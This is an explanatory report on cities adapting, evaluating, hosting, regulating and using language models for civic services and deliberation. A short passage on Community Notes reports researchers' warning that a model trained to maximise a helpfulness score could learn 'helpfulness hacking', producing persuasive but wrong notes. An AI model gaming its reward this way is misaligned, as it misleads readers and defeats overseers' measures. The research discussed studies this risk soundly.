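One way to avoid copying the dominant group is to reward only what opposed groups both like. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes this method, called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, for Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts and other users rate whether it helps.

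Community Notes explains each rating with a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

The first term is a baseline for all ratings, and i(user) allows for people who rate everything generously. The last term accounts for viewpoint and is positive if the note and the user lean the same way and negative if they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's helpfulness score.

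In a simplified example, the baseline is 0.5, every user is equally generous, and supporters of the four-storey building have a viewpoint of +1 and opponents −1. Every supporter rates one note 1 and every opponent rates it 0. A viewpoint of 0.5 for the note fully explains these ratings (0.5 + 0.5 and 0.5 − 0.5), so its helpfulness score is 0. Everyone rates another note 0.8. Viewpoint explains none of the 0.3 above the baseline, so the note's helpfulness score is 0.3. Like the group-aware consensus score in Polis, this method favours support from both sides, but it places people along a scale instead of dividing them into a fixed number of groups.

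Li and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict how different types of users would rate a new note. They would use these predictions to calculate the note's expected helpfulness score and reward the language model for raising it. They report no model trained this way.

They also warn that a model that only maximises this score would probably settle on bland, inoffensive text. It might also learn to write notes that are persuasive to everyone but wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Under their proposal, people would still rate every note before it appears on Community Notes, which provides a safeguard. A town would have a similar safeguard if the model drafted a summary of public comments and both sides reviewed it before the hearing. An assistant that answers residents directly has no such check, so this kind of training seems a worse fit for it.

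A small town may also lack the data to estimate each resident's viewpoint. X can do this because it collects ratings from a huge number of people on many subjects. Sixty residents who each rate a handful of summaries would give a much less reliable estimate.

### How well do models match communities?

Much of this training would be unnecessary if existing models could already tell what a community prefers. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025 on 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. In the most direct task, the model gets a profile of a community, a post and about four replies, and must pick the reply the community liked best.

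The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-4o was right 39% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is closer to what a town could run itself, was right 30% of the time. Predicting how opinion divides across all the replies was even harder. Accuracy also fell in small communities, which is a problem for a town. Newer models may well do better than the ones tested.

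Models scored much higher at working out which community a set of replies came from, with GPT-4o at 84%. But GPT-4o did nearly as well without seeing how the community had voted, so it was probably recognising the topic rather than the community's preferences.

Reddit votes are an imperfect measure of a community's preferences, since a joke posted early can get more votes than a careful answer. Lin and Wei also had to estimate the number of votes, because Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the effect of giving models more context. Every model they tested this on did better with a written summary of the community than with only its basic description, and better still with actual conversations. A town can give a model this kind of context today by putting real examples in the prompt or retrieving them.

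### Fine-tuning, retrieval or prompting?

The right method depends mostly on what the town wants to add.

| What to add | Start with | When fine-tuning helps |
|---|---|---|
| Changing facts, such as fees and height limits | Retrieval | If the model uses the documents badly, for instance by leaving out section numbers |
| Stable rules, such as never predicting a vote | A prompt, with self-checks if needed | If the model keeps breaking the rule in tests |
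| Tone | A prompt with a few sample answers | If the samples don't carry over to new questions |
| A language the model handles poorly | A test by speakers, then fine-tuning | From the beginning, with a glossary supplied by retrieval |

The case for retrieval is strongest for local facts. *Collective Narrative Grounding* reports a test of GPT-5 on 20 questions based on residents' stories from its mapping workshops in Atlanta. GPT-5 got four completely right, 12 partly right or too vague, and three wrong; the paper doesn't account for the remaining one. Typical mistakes included naming the wrong local official and confusing two nearby places. In most of these cases, the missing fact was already in the stories.

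The same paper reviewed 1,000 wrong answers by language models to questions about US counties. Missing facts caused 32% of them, cultural misunderstandings 23%, confused geography 12% and outdated information 9%. Supplying the right local documents could plausibly fix most of these errors, but the researchers didn't rerun the test with the stories added, which would have been inexpensive and very useful.

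Retrieval also makes it easier for people to withdraw what they have shared. Each story in *Collective Narrative Grounding* has a label that shows whether the community has verified it, disputes it or has retracted it. If a resident regrets sharing a story about walking home at night, the town can remove it from the collection and the model will no longer retrieve it. If the town had trained an adapter on the story, it would have to retrain the adapter without that story.

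The evidence is mixed on whether training or prompting is better for teaching a model norms and tone. Gerard and Volkova found that training worked better than putting examples in the prompt, but they used a small, old model that is probably bad at learning from a prompt. Their study of military bloggers found that simple instructions worked well. Lin and Wei fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on their Reddit data to predict how individuals would answer social surveys. In most subject areas, this worked better than giving the model real statements from people with similar backgrounds, though the statements worked better for questions about social inequality. Combining the two methods didn't reliably improve on either one alone. With a strong current model, it makes sense to start with a page of clear instructions.

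The best reason to fine-tune a model is to improve how it handles a language, and the usual obstacle is too little text. The threshold of 30,000 translation pairs that Data & Society mentions is for Google's system. A model that already handles Portuguese well might need fewer pairs to improve at Cape Verdean Creole, which takes most of its vocabulary from Portuguese. A city with only 1,000 pairs could keep 200 for testing and try the other 800 both as training data and as examples for retrieval.

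A small language can also provide more training data than its size suggests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assembled about 46,000 examples for Romansh, which has around 60,000 speakers. The examples included dictionary entries in both directions, translated sentences, and exercises in telling Romansh's six written varieties apart. A similar collection for Cape Verdean Creole seems possible if good dictionaries exist and their owners agree.

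A workable rule is to put anything that could change before the next training run into the documents, and anything a person can state in a sentence into the prompt. Fine-tuning is for the rest, which is mostly language and the kind of judgement that residents can recognise in an answer but can't write down as instructions. Even then, the town should first show that the prompt and documents alone fail on its own test questions.

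### Does this training come too late?

All of these methods begin with a finished base model. *The Civic LLM Working Paper* objects that pre-training has by then determined how the model represents public life. Text from the web mostly treats democracy as choice and procedure, and rarely as something people build together. Fine-tuning and human feedback can guide the model's behaviour but don't change its underlying categories. The paper proposes organising and weighting the training text around an explicit list of civic roles, institutions, practices and values.

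The paper predicts only "small but measurable shifts" in how a model frames questions by default, and it presents no trained model. It proposes using the civic list both to choose the original training text and during fine-tuning, so later training still has a role.

Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, make a related argument and test it on three open-weight models. They gave each model two versions of 100 everyday situations, changing a single word, such as "communal" to "independent". They then found the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates the two versions, and measured where 35 neutral situations fell along it, from 0 at the independent end to 1 at the communal end. Llama 2 scored −0.047, slightly beyond the independent end. On a similar scale for honesty, it scored 0.707.

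The newer Llama 3 scored 0.905 for honesty, but its civic scores did not improve. Ceresa and Ceresa attribute the rise in honesty to better alignment training, and conclude that civic reasoning is missing because nobody has trained models for it. If they are right, this is evidence against the "too late" objection, since alignment training happens after pre-training. However, the two Llama models also differ in size and pre-training data, which could explain some of the difference in honesty. A model that prefers "independent" to "communal" when a child falls over in a park may also still understand the duties of a planning board. The paper measures the model's internal activity, while a town would care more about the quality of its answers.

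The objection matters little in practice for most of what a town needs. An assistant can quote the height limit and explain how to object without a deep concept of citizenship. The objection is much stronger for language, because an adapter trained on a thousand sentence pairs has little to build on if the base model's training data included very little of the language. A town can't afford to redo pre-training, but it can choose a base model with this in mind. Apertus's pre-training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. Because the data is public, Boston could check how much of it is in Cape Verdean Creole before paying for any training.

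## What does a city need to run one?

A city that wants its own model has to choose and test a base model, arrange computing, comply with the law, and hire staff to maintain the model. The staff usually cost more than the computing.

### Choosing a base model

No city is likely to train a model from scratch. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) estimates that the computing for the first version of Apertus would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers spent most of six months on it, and about 80 others helped.

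The choice is therefore between a fully open model and an open-weight model whose training data is secret but which probably gives better answers. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. Fully open models are further behind. The first Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, the knowledge test that Anthropic used in its 2023 experiment, while GPT-5 scores above 92%. Sanders and Schneier put Apertus roughly level with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Version 1.5 can also process images and audio, and Rietz-Pankoke, Russo and Anchisi (2026) report better reasoning and instruction-following in the release announcement. A year after Apertus first launched, Ibrahim still found weaknesses on key tasks.

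Public bodies and newsrooms have still found uses for Apertus. The Canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, translates sensitive government documents with it instead of sending them to a commercial provider. The canton uses a fine-tuned version, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. In Basel, the online news outlet Bajour runs its own copy to prepare local political news for a daily newsletter. Bajour also built a search tool that lets its journalists trace a politician's position through years of cantonal parliament transcripts and compare it with what the politician did later. In all of these uses, someone who knows the material can check the output before the public relies on it, which makes a weaker model more acceptable. An assistant that answers residents directly needs to make fewer errors.

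Singapore's experience shows how hard the trade-off is. The government-backed AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch on permissively licensed text. Most of its more recent models are fine-tuned versions of open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, whose training data is secret. Sanders and Schneier report that a coming version will be built on Apertus.

Full openness is most useful to a city that takes advantage of it. A city attorney, for instance, could confirm how the developers treated copyright. The Apertus team removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. A city that never looks at the data gains much less, although it may benefit when outside researchers do.

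A file of weights can't send data back to its developer, so the more reasonable worry about Chinese models is that nobody outside the company knows what it trained the model to say or avoid. This probably matters less than quoting the right section of the code when the model answers questions about building heights, but it could matter a lot when the model summarises a political argument. The sensible approach is to run both kinds of model on the city's own test questions and choose the fully open one if the difference is small.

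### How Amsterdam compared its options

*From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) describes "Grip on LLMs", Amsterdam's set of tests for choosing language models for government work in Dutch. The team started by asking people in the city organisation what mattered to them.

An advisory board of nine in-house experts included AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer. In March 2025, seven of the nine rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion a 5, and five gave factuality a 5. Cost averaged 3.7. Knowledge of Dutch culture and knowledge of the organisation's own data and context scored lowest.

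That result weakens the case for local fine-tuning, because local knowledge is much of what its advocates hope to add. But seven people is a tiny sample, and the board may have assumed that a city can supply its own data through retrieval. The board did ask for tests of how well models use Amsterdam's documents, so the experts probably thought local data was important but did not think it had to be in the weights.

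In their discussions, board members also raised honesty, a value missing from the questionnaire. They said they could accept a model that failed to answer a question, as long as it was honest about its limits. Samson and colleagues therefore measured honesty separately from factuality.

They then interviewed 18 data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers about how the city chooses models in practice. The interviewees found existing leaderboards confusing, and even technical staff couldn't tell what a benchmark score would mean for their project. Some teams wanted more political guidance on sensitive projects. Interviewees also admitted that, if shown raw scores, they would be tempted to pick the highest and ignore everything else. Amsterdam's public overview therefore rates quality from 1 to 5.

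The last group was 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, and no residents took part. The users cared most about quality and factuality, by a large margin, and much less than the board did about inclusion and sustainability. Samson and colleagues suggest that users may be less aware of the wider risks, but they didn't investigate. It may also be that people who use a chatbot every day know what they need from it. The researchers used the survey mainly to check that they hadn't missed anything, so the experts' priorities shaped the result.

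The city settled on six dimensions:

- Factuality, using Dutch translations of three standard tests, each cut down to 100 questions.
- Honesty, using 530 Dutch prompts that a model should not simply answer, for instance because they contain a false premise or ask about recent events.
- Social bias, using questions that invite stereotypes about age and disability, and simulated hiring decisions that vary the applicant's gender and origin.
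- Energy use per 1,000 prompts.
- Cost per 1,000 prompts.
- Openness of the training data.

It also tested two everyday jobs, summarising documents and rewriting official language in plainer Dutch. None of the 31 models came first on everything.

| Model | Type | Factuality (1–5) | Honesty (1–5) | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed, American | 4 | 1 | $0.87 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open-weight, Chinese | 4 | 2 | $0.63 |
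| Mistral Small 24B | Open-weight, French | 3 | 3 | $0.15 |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open, Swiss | 2 | 3 | $0.68 |
| GEITje 7B | Fine-tuned for Dutch | 1 | 2 | $0.08 |

(The paper gives some of these costs in dollars in one place and in euros in another, without changing the numbers.)

GPT-5 had the highest factuality score but the lowest honesty score, with answers that acknowledged the model's limits on only 14% of the prompts where they should have. Mistral Small's rate was 41%, and it also had low bias and a low price. In general, better models cost more and used more energy, but the more expensive ones were not less biased.

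GEITje, a small model, is the most interesting case for a city considering fine-tuning. It got the lowest mark for factuality but was the only one of the 31 models to get a 5 for rewriting text in plainer Dutch. This fits the view that fine-tuning is better at improving a model's language than its knowledge.

The rankings are out of date because none of these models is current. Samson and colleagues also turned off or minimized extended reasoning in models that work through a problem before answering, which probably lowered several of their scores. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 70B got a 1 for factuality, while an ordinary Llama 70B got a 3. The tests don't cover retrieval from city documents or safety, which a city has to check again after any fine-tuning. Another city should copy Amsterdam's method, add questions written by its own residents and run it on the models available at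 the time.

### Finding somewhere to run it

A single city needs only modest hardware. Amsterdam ran a compressed version of Apertus 70B on one H100, a powerful GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing). The smaller Apertus model, with 8 billion weights, can run on ordinary server processors. This model got the same factuality rating as the large one at about a tenth of the cost per prompt, but a lower honesty rating.

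Turning a model file into a public service takes more work. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, list what one team had to add: a chat page, an interface for other software, log-ins, a firewall, a system that sends each question to an available machine, a filter for prohibited topics, and several kinds of storage. The standard program for serving open models didn't support Apertus until a few weeks before the model's release. Amazon and Intel employees wrote most of this account, so its praise for their products deserves some scepticism, but the list of parts is useful.

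Advocates of public AI want governments to provide much of this. The Public AI Network (2024) defines public AI by three features: universal access, either free or at cost; ultimate control by the public; and funding that keeps the resulting models, data and services available permanently. The last may matter most to a city, which needs to know that its base model and host will still exist in five years.

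*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and the think tank Open Future, turns the idea into a policy plan. It recommends that governments ensure there is always at least one fully open model with abilities close to those of the best closed models, along with smaller specialised models. It also calls for public computing, high-quality public datasets, training for the people who would use these resources, and a new institution to coordinate the work.

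The "gradient of publicness" has six levels. At the first, companies share useful components, as Meta did with the programming toolkit PyTorch. Spain's ALIA is at the sixth, where the data, model and computing are all public. The American model OLMo is at level five because it is fully open but relies on commercial computing.

If governments adopted these proposals, a city could get a good base model, machine time and perhaps training data in its residents' languages. But both plans are written for national policymakers and funders, and neither guarantees a city a share. Public ownership of a model doesn't guarantee a city a say in its development either. Sanders and Schneier point out that the scientists behind Apertus are public employees who deliberately keep the project independent of Switzerland's political institutions. They don't want to give up decisions about their own work. As a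 result, a Swiss town has little more influence over Apertus than over Qwen, although it can see how Apertus was made.

The Public AI Inference Utility comes closest to a working public supply of hosted models. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes an open-source website and API where people can use Apertus, SEA-LION and other publicly developed models without hosting them. The service has separate system prompts for Switzerland and Singapore, and experimental collections of national documents for retrieval. A city could ask for the same on a smaller scale. The service had more than 15,000 users in its first week, and Jourdan and colleagues say thousands of people now use it daily.

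Donors cover most of Public AI's costs. Its *About us* page lists Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as funders. Metagov, a non-profit, handles the money. Sanders and Schneier list donated computing from the Swiss supercomputing centre, the cloud companies Amazon Web Services and Cudo, and national programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore. Advertising also subsidises free access. Public AI plans to add paid tiers and hopes governments will contribute.

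Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) reports that the launch needed about $124,000 in Amazon credits to run three groups of eight GPUs in Zurich for three months, with a target of 2,500 simultaneous users. The credits lasted much longer than the team expected. Afterwards, the team began using cheaper Intel processors for models with about 8 billion weights.

The Utility is a good place for a city to try a model before paying for anything. Relying on it for a permanent service would be risky, because it doesn't yet have the permanent funding that the Public AI Network asks for. A city that wants to depend on it should get a contract and keep a copy of the model, its adapter and its documents.

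### What it would cost a mid-sized city

The illustrative budget below is for a city of 250,000 people that fine-tunes a model the size of Apertus 70B for its zoning assistant, which residents ask 200,000 questions a year. It uses $6 per GPU-hour, the lower of the two commercial rates in Sanders and Schneier's estimate. It also assumes $130,000 a year for a full-time post, $60 an hour for the planners who write and mark answers, and the staffing levels shown. The right-hand column is for a city that shares the work with nine others.

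| When | Item | One city alone | Each of ten cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Writing and checking 2,000 training examples | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Once | 200 GPU-hours of training | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Once | Writing 500 test questions | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Once | Building the service | $65,000 | $10,000 |
| Once | Legal and privacy review | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Once | Total | $141,200 | $71,200 |
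| Yearly | Hosting on two GPUs, or four shared by ten cities | $105,000 | $21,000 |
| Yearly | Storage, log-ins and filters | $15,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly | Marking 2,000 test answers, with two people on each | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly | Two full-time staff, or half a post plus a share of three | $260,000 | $104,000 |
| Yearly | Total | $400,000 | $148,000 |

Training the model is the cheapest item in the table, and writing good examples costs more than thirty times as much. The 200 training hours would cover dozens of runs like IrregularChat's, which used about three hours, although on a smaller model.

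Most of the hosting bill pays for idle machines. Amsterdam's figure of $0.68 per 1,000 prompts buys about seven minutes of GPU time at $6 an hour, so 200,000 questions a year would keep one GPU busy for less than a day. Questions with long documents attached take more time, but even ten times as much would leave the GPUs idle for most of the year. The city pays for two GPUs around the clock because people may ask questions at any hour and one GPU may fail.

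The city could pay less by switching the machines off at night or using an 8-billion-weight model on ordinary processors. Prices also vary a lot. The Zurich credits work out at about $2.40 per GPU-hour for older chips, and at that rate the city's hosting would cost around $41,000.

At Amsterdam's price, a closed model such as GPT-5 would answer the same 200,000 questions for about $170. But the city would still have to run the service, test the answers and keep the documents up to date, so its yearly bill would fall only from $400,000 to about $295,000. The city pays the extra $105,000 to keep residents' questions on machines it controls and to decide when the model changes. Whether that is worth it depends on how sensitive the questions are, and for questions about opening hours it clearly isn't.

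Staff are the largest cost either way. Data & Society lists people to build, deploy and keep evaluating the model, plus somebody to work with the community it serves. A city of this size might combine these roles into two posts, but if one person leaves, it could have a model that nobody knows how to fix. This is a good reason to pool staff even if money is not a problem. Data & Society suggests that the GovAI Coalition could hire developers on its members' behalf.

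Pooling cuts the yearly cost by 63% in this example. One set of servers can hold a single base model and apply each city's adapter when its residents ask a question, so cities can share machines and still have different rules. They can't easily share the work of marking answers, because only local planners and residents know whether an answer is right for their city. The cities would have to agree on a base model and when to replace it. Ten cities that want a model for the same language, such as Cape Verdean Creole, could also share training examples.

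These numbers seem at least plausible compared with a real public budget. The Canton of Zurich will spend CHF 2.76 million initially and CHF 3.87 million a year on AI infrastructure for its public services, according to Swissinfo's *Zurich to spend millions on AI-assisted public services* (2026). The canton has about 1.6 million residents, so the yearly cost is around CHF 2.40 per resident, compared with $1.60 in the example, though the canton is presumably paying for much more than one assistant.

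### Does fine-tuning make a city a "provider"?

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider is usually whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. These duties would be a heavy burden for a European city that had only trained an adapter.

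A city that fine-tunes an open model almost certainly won't have to meet the EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification has to use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

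The guidelines measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic sums a chip carries out, and offer an approximation for language models:

computing ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Apertus has 70 billion of them and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the city's 2,000 examples average 500 tokens and training goes through them three times, for a total of 3 million tokens:

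6 × 70 billion × 3 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The threshold is more than 1.6 million times higher. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so only the number of tokens differs, and the city would need 5 trillion of them to reach the one-third threshold. A billion tokens of old council minutes would be 0.02% of that.

Many developers don't publish how much computing they used to train their models. If the city can't find or estimate that figure, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 26,000 times the computing used in the city's training run.

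The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission enforces these rules and says it will follow its own interpretation. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", and that they then have duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

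If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may distribute and use its model, a city that builds the model into a service there counts as the provider, whether or not it fine-tunes the model. A European city should therefore read the base model's terms before it starts.

### High-risk uses

A city that has no duties under the Act for a model can still have duties for the system it builds around that model, depending on what the system does. The Act classes some uses as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits. An assistant that explains how to object to a four-storey building probably isn't high-risk, but using the same model to screen welfare applications would be.

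The high-risk duties, which include risk management and human oversight, don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains. A city that starts building a benefits tool now should design it for the 2027 rules, because it will probably still be using the tool then.

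### Residents' records

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act, and data protection law applies separately. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a city to have a legal basis for using personal data, to use no more than it needs and, in many cases, to delete a person's data when they ask.

Real questions from residents make attractive training examples, but they contain many names, addresses and complaints about neighbours, and removing one person's details later may mean retraining the adapter. The city can avoid most of these problems by having planners rewrite the questions without personal details and by keeping case files in an access-controlled database rather than in the weights.

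Running the model locally reduces the number of outsiders who see residents' data, so it suits Ticino's sensitive documents. Amsterdam instead used dedicated copies of closed models in its own cloud environment, and excluded any model whose provider's data terms didn't meet the city's privacy requirements. A city also has to decide how long to keep its chat logs. In the United States, which has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, a state's public-records law may let other people request them.

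### Licences

A model's licence determines what a city may do with it after downloading it. Apertus uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows people to modify the model, use it commercially and pass it on. Other licences limit the model to research or non-commercial use, forbid redistribution or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The Commission doesn't count licences with these limits as free and open-source.

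That definition mainly determines which developers can skip some of the AI Act's paperwork, but a city can also use it as a checklist. The ten cities in the cost example would need permission to modify the base model and to share the modified version with each other. A model restricted to non-commercial use might be fine for a free zoning assistant but cause problems once a contractor runs the assistant for a fee.

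A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its licence. Amsterdam's overview lists China's Qwen3 32B as open, but Google's Gemma 3 27B and Cohere's Aya Expanse as restricted. Training data can also have its own terms, especially if a language community contributed it.

### State laws in the United States

New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) puts the New York law's revenue threshold at $500 million a year. Many city governments take in more than that, so their revenue alone wouldn't exempt them from the law.

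California's law normally doesn't apply to cities because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 16 times as many as Apertus needed. A city that adapts a model the size of Apertus therefore doesn't need to worry about it. California counts later fine-tuning together with the original training, so a city that wants to fine-tune an open-weight model above the threshold should ask a lawyer.

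## Can a local model help residents deliberate?

Helping residents deliberate at a planning hearing is harder for a town's model than answering questions about the zoning code, because residents disagree and the model's wording can favour one side. General-purpose models can already do much of this work. Local tuning should help if the model is poor at a language residents speak, but training it on the community's opinions could make it worse at mediating between residents.

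### Five jobs for a model

| Job | What an error could do | Would local tuning help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Residents argue from the wrong height limit | Rarely, since retrieval can supply the facts |
| Translate | A resident's objection reaches the others garbled | Yes, if the model handles the language poorly |
| Summarise | The board never learns about a minority's concern | A little, with local names and terms |
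| Moderate | A quiet resident never gets to speak | Probably not |
| Draft common statements | Residents appear to agree when they don't | Training for the task helps, but training on local opinions could do harm |

Tailoring information can cause problems even when the information is accurate. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that if a system tailors background material to each participant's education, people in the same discussion may work from different facts. The town can avoid this by giving everyone the same documents.

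AI summaries can distort what people said. In Weinberg's invented example, a state receives 15,000 responses in three languages about healthcare. The AI summary folds Spanish speakers' worries about undocumented residents into "access and affordability". It also reports a split between rural clinics and urban hospitals as broad agreement, and even the organisers can't easily spot these distortions.

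*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found part of this problem in real models. Participants reported whether they thought their opinion was a minority one, and the models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time on each of two questions. Every model's summaries represented the minority opinions less well than the other opinions.

Local tuning wouldn't necessarily fix this, since an opinion few people hold takes up little space in any short summary. Letting people check the result would be more useful. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system categorised their comments so they can report mistakes. The civic-participation platform Make.org lets researchers and practitioners audit and correct its AI summaries, according to *Eighteen months in, Democratic Commons charts a path for bias-aware AI*. A small town could also have a clerk read everything. At a minute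 each, the three hundred comments on the four-storey building would take five hours.

Moderation seems to need little local knowledge. Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform manages the speaking queue and the agenda for small video discussions, and privately encourages quiet participants to speak. It can also suggest arguments that the group has barely discussed. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026), written by the platform's developers, describes a Finnish experiment that randomly assigned people to one of three settings: a meeting in person with a human moderator, a video chat with a human moderator, or the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three. This suggests that software can handle the routine parts of moderation, though it doesn't prove that the discussions were equally fair.

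A model can also help people phrase what they want to say. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings, which that person could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed their policy positions.

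### The Habermas Machine

Drafting a statement that both sides can accept is the most ambitious of the five jobs. The main experiment is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

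The system contains two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. One writes possible group statements, and the other predicts how each participant would rank them. If five residents used it to discuss the four-storey building, it would work like this:

1. Each resident privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. The first model combines these in different ways to produce a number of candidate statements, say 32.
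3. The second model reads each resident's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings. The voting rule prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
5. The residents see the leading candidates and rank them for real. They then write private critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the residents rank those too.

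The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question. The residents never speak to each other.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length.

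However, the human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critique stage. Separate raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index is the percentage of the group on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The index rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person in every five groups switching to the larger side. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge.

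This effect may come more from the procedure than from the AI. Participants' views converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

The election also does little to protect minorities. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the Schulze method as an example of a suitable voting rule. It compares candidate statements in pairs, so a statement that three of the five residents rank first wins however much the other two dislike it. Any protection has to come from the choice of candidate statements and from the critiques.

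The critiques seemed to help the minority. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. By a measure of how closely texts resemble each other, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%.

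The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. The results were similar. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. This virtual assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. If all five residents wrongly believed that the street was zoned for three storeys, their group statement would probably contain the same mistake.

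*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that high ratings can't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the model just found wording that nobody minded. On the building, "new homes should respect the character of the street" might please everyone, but the board would still have to vote on the fourth storey. Vague wording can't fully explain the results, though, because participants rated their positions on the issues separately and those ratings converged too. The scholar Volpe raises a deeper objection, summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), that Habermas himself never said deliberation should aim for consensus.

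The most useful finding for a town considering fine-tuning is that the system built on Chinchilla, a small and dated model, outperformed a prompted version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger one. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the ranking model on people's actual preferences.

That is good evidence for training a model to mediate, but not for training it on one community's values. The training data came from 2,110 people across the UK who discussed a wide range of questions, and a town with one planning dispute couldn't collect a similar dataset. DeepMind has published the questions and data, so somebody could train an open-weight version for many towns to share. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old, and a current model might mediate well enough with a good prompt.

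### Newer experiments

Later research gives more reasons for caution. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. Each group had three five-minute text discussions. In the larger of the paper's two studies, each group had one discussion with each of two kinds of AI facilitator and one without any facilitator.

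The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mostly because it felt more inclusive, though the transcripts showed that participation was about as unequal as before. The facilitators also shifted the share that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. If a town used one to help residents divide $1 million, a shift of that size would move $55,000. Participants reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted the money.

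These were very short discussions among strangers, so the numbers may not apply to a planning meeting. But the results show that a town can't rely on a satisfaction survey to find out whether its mediator is neutral.

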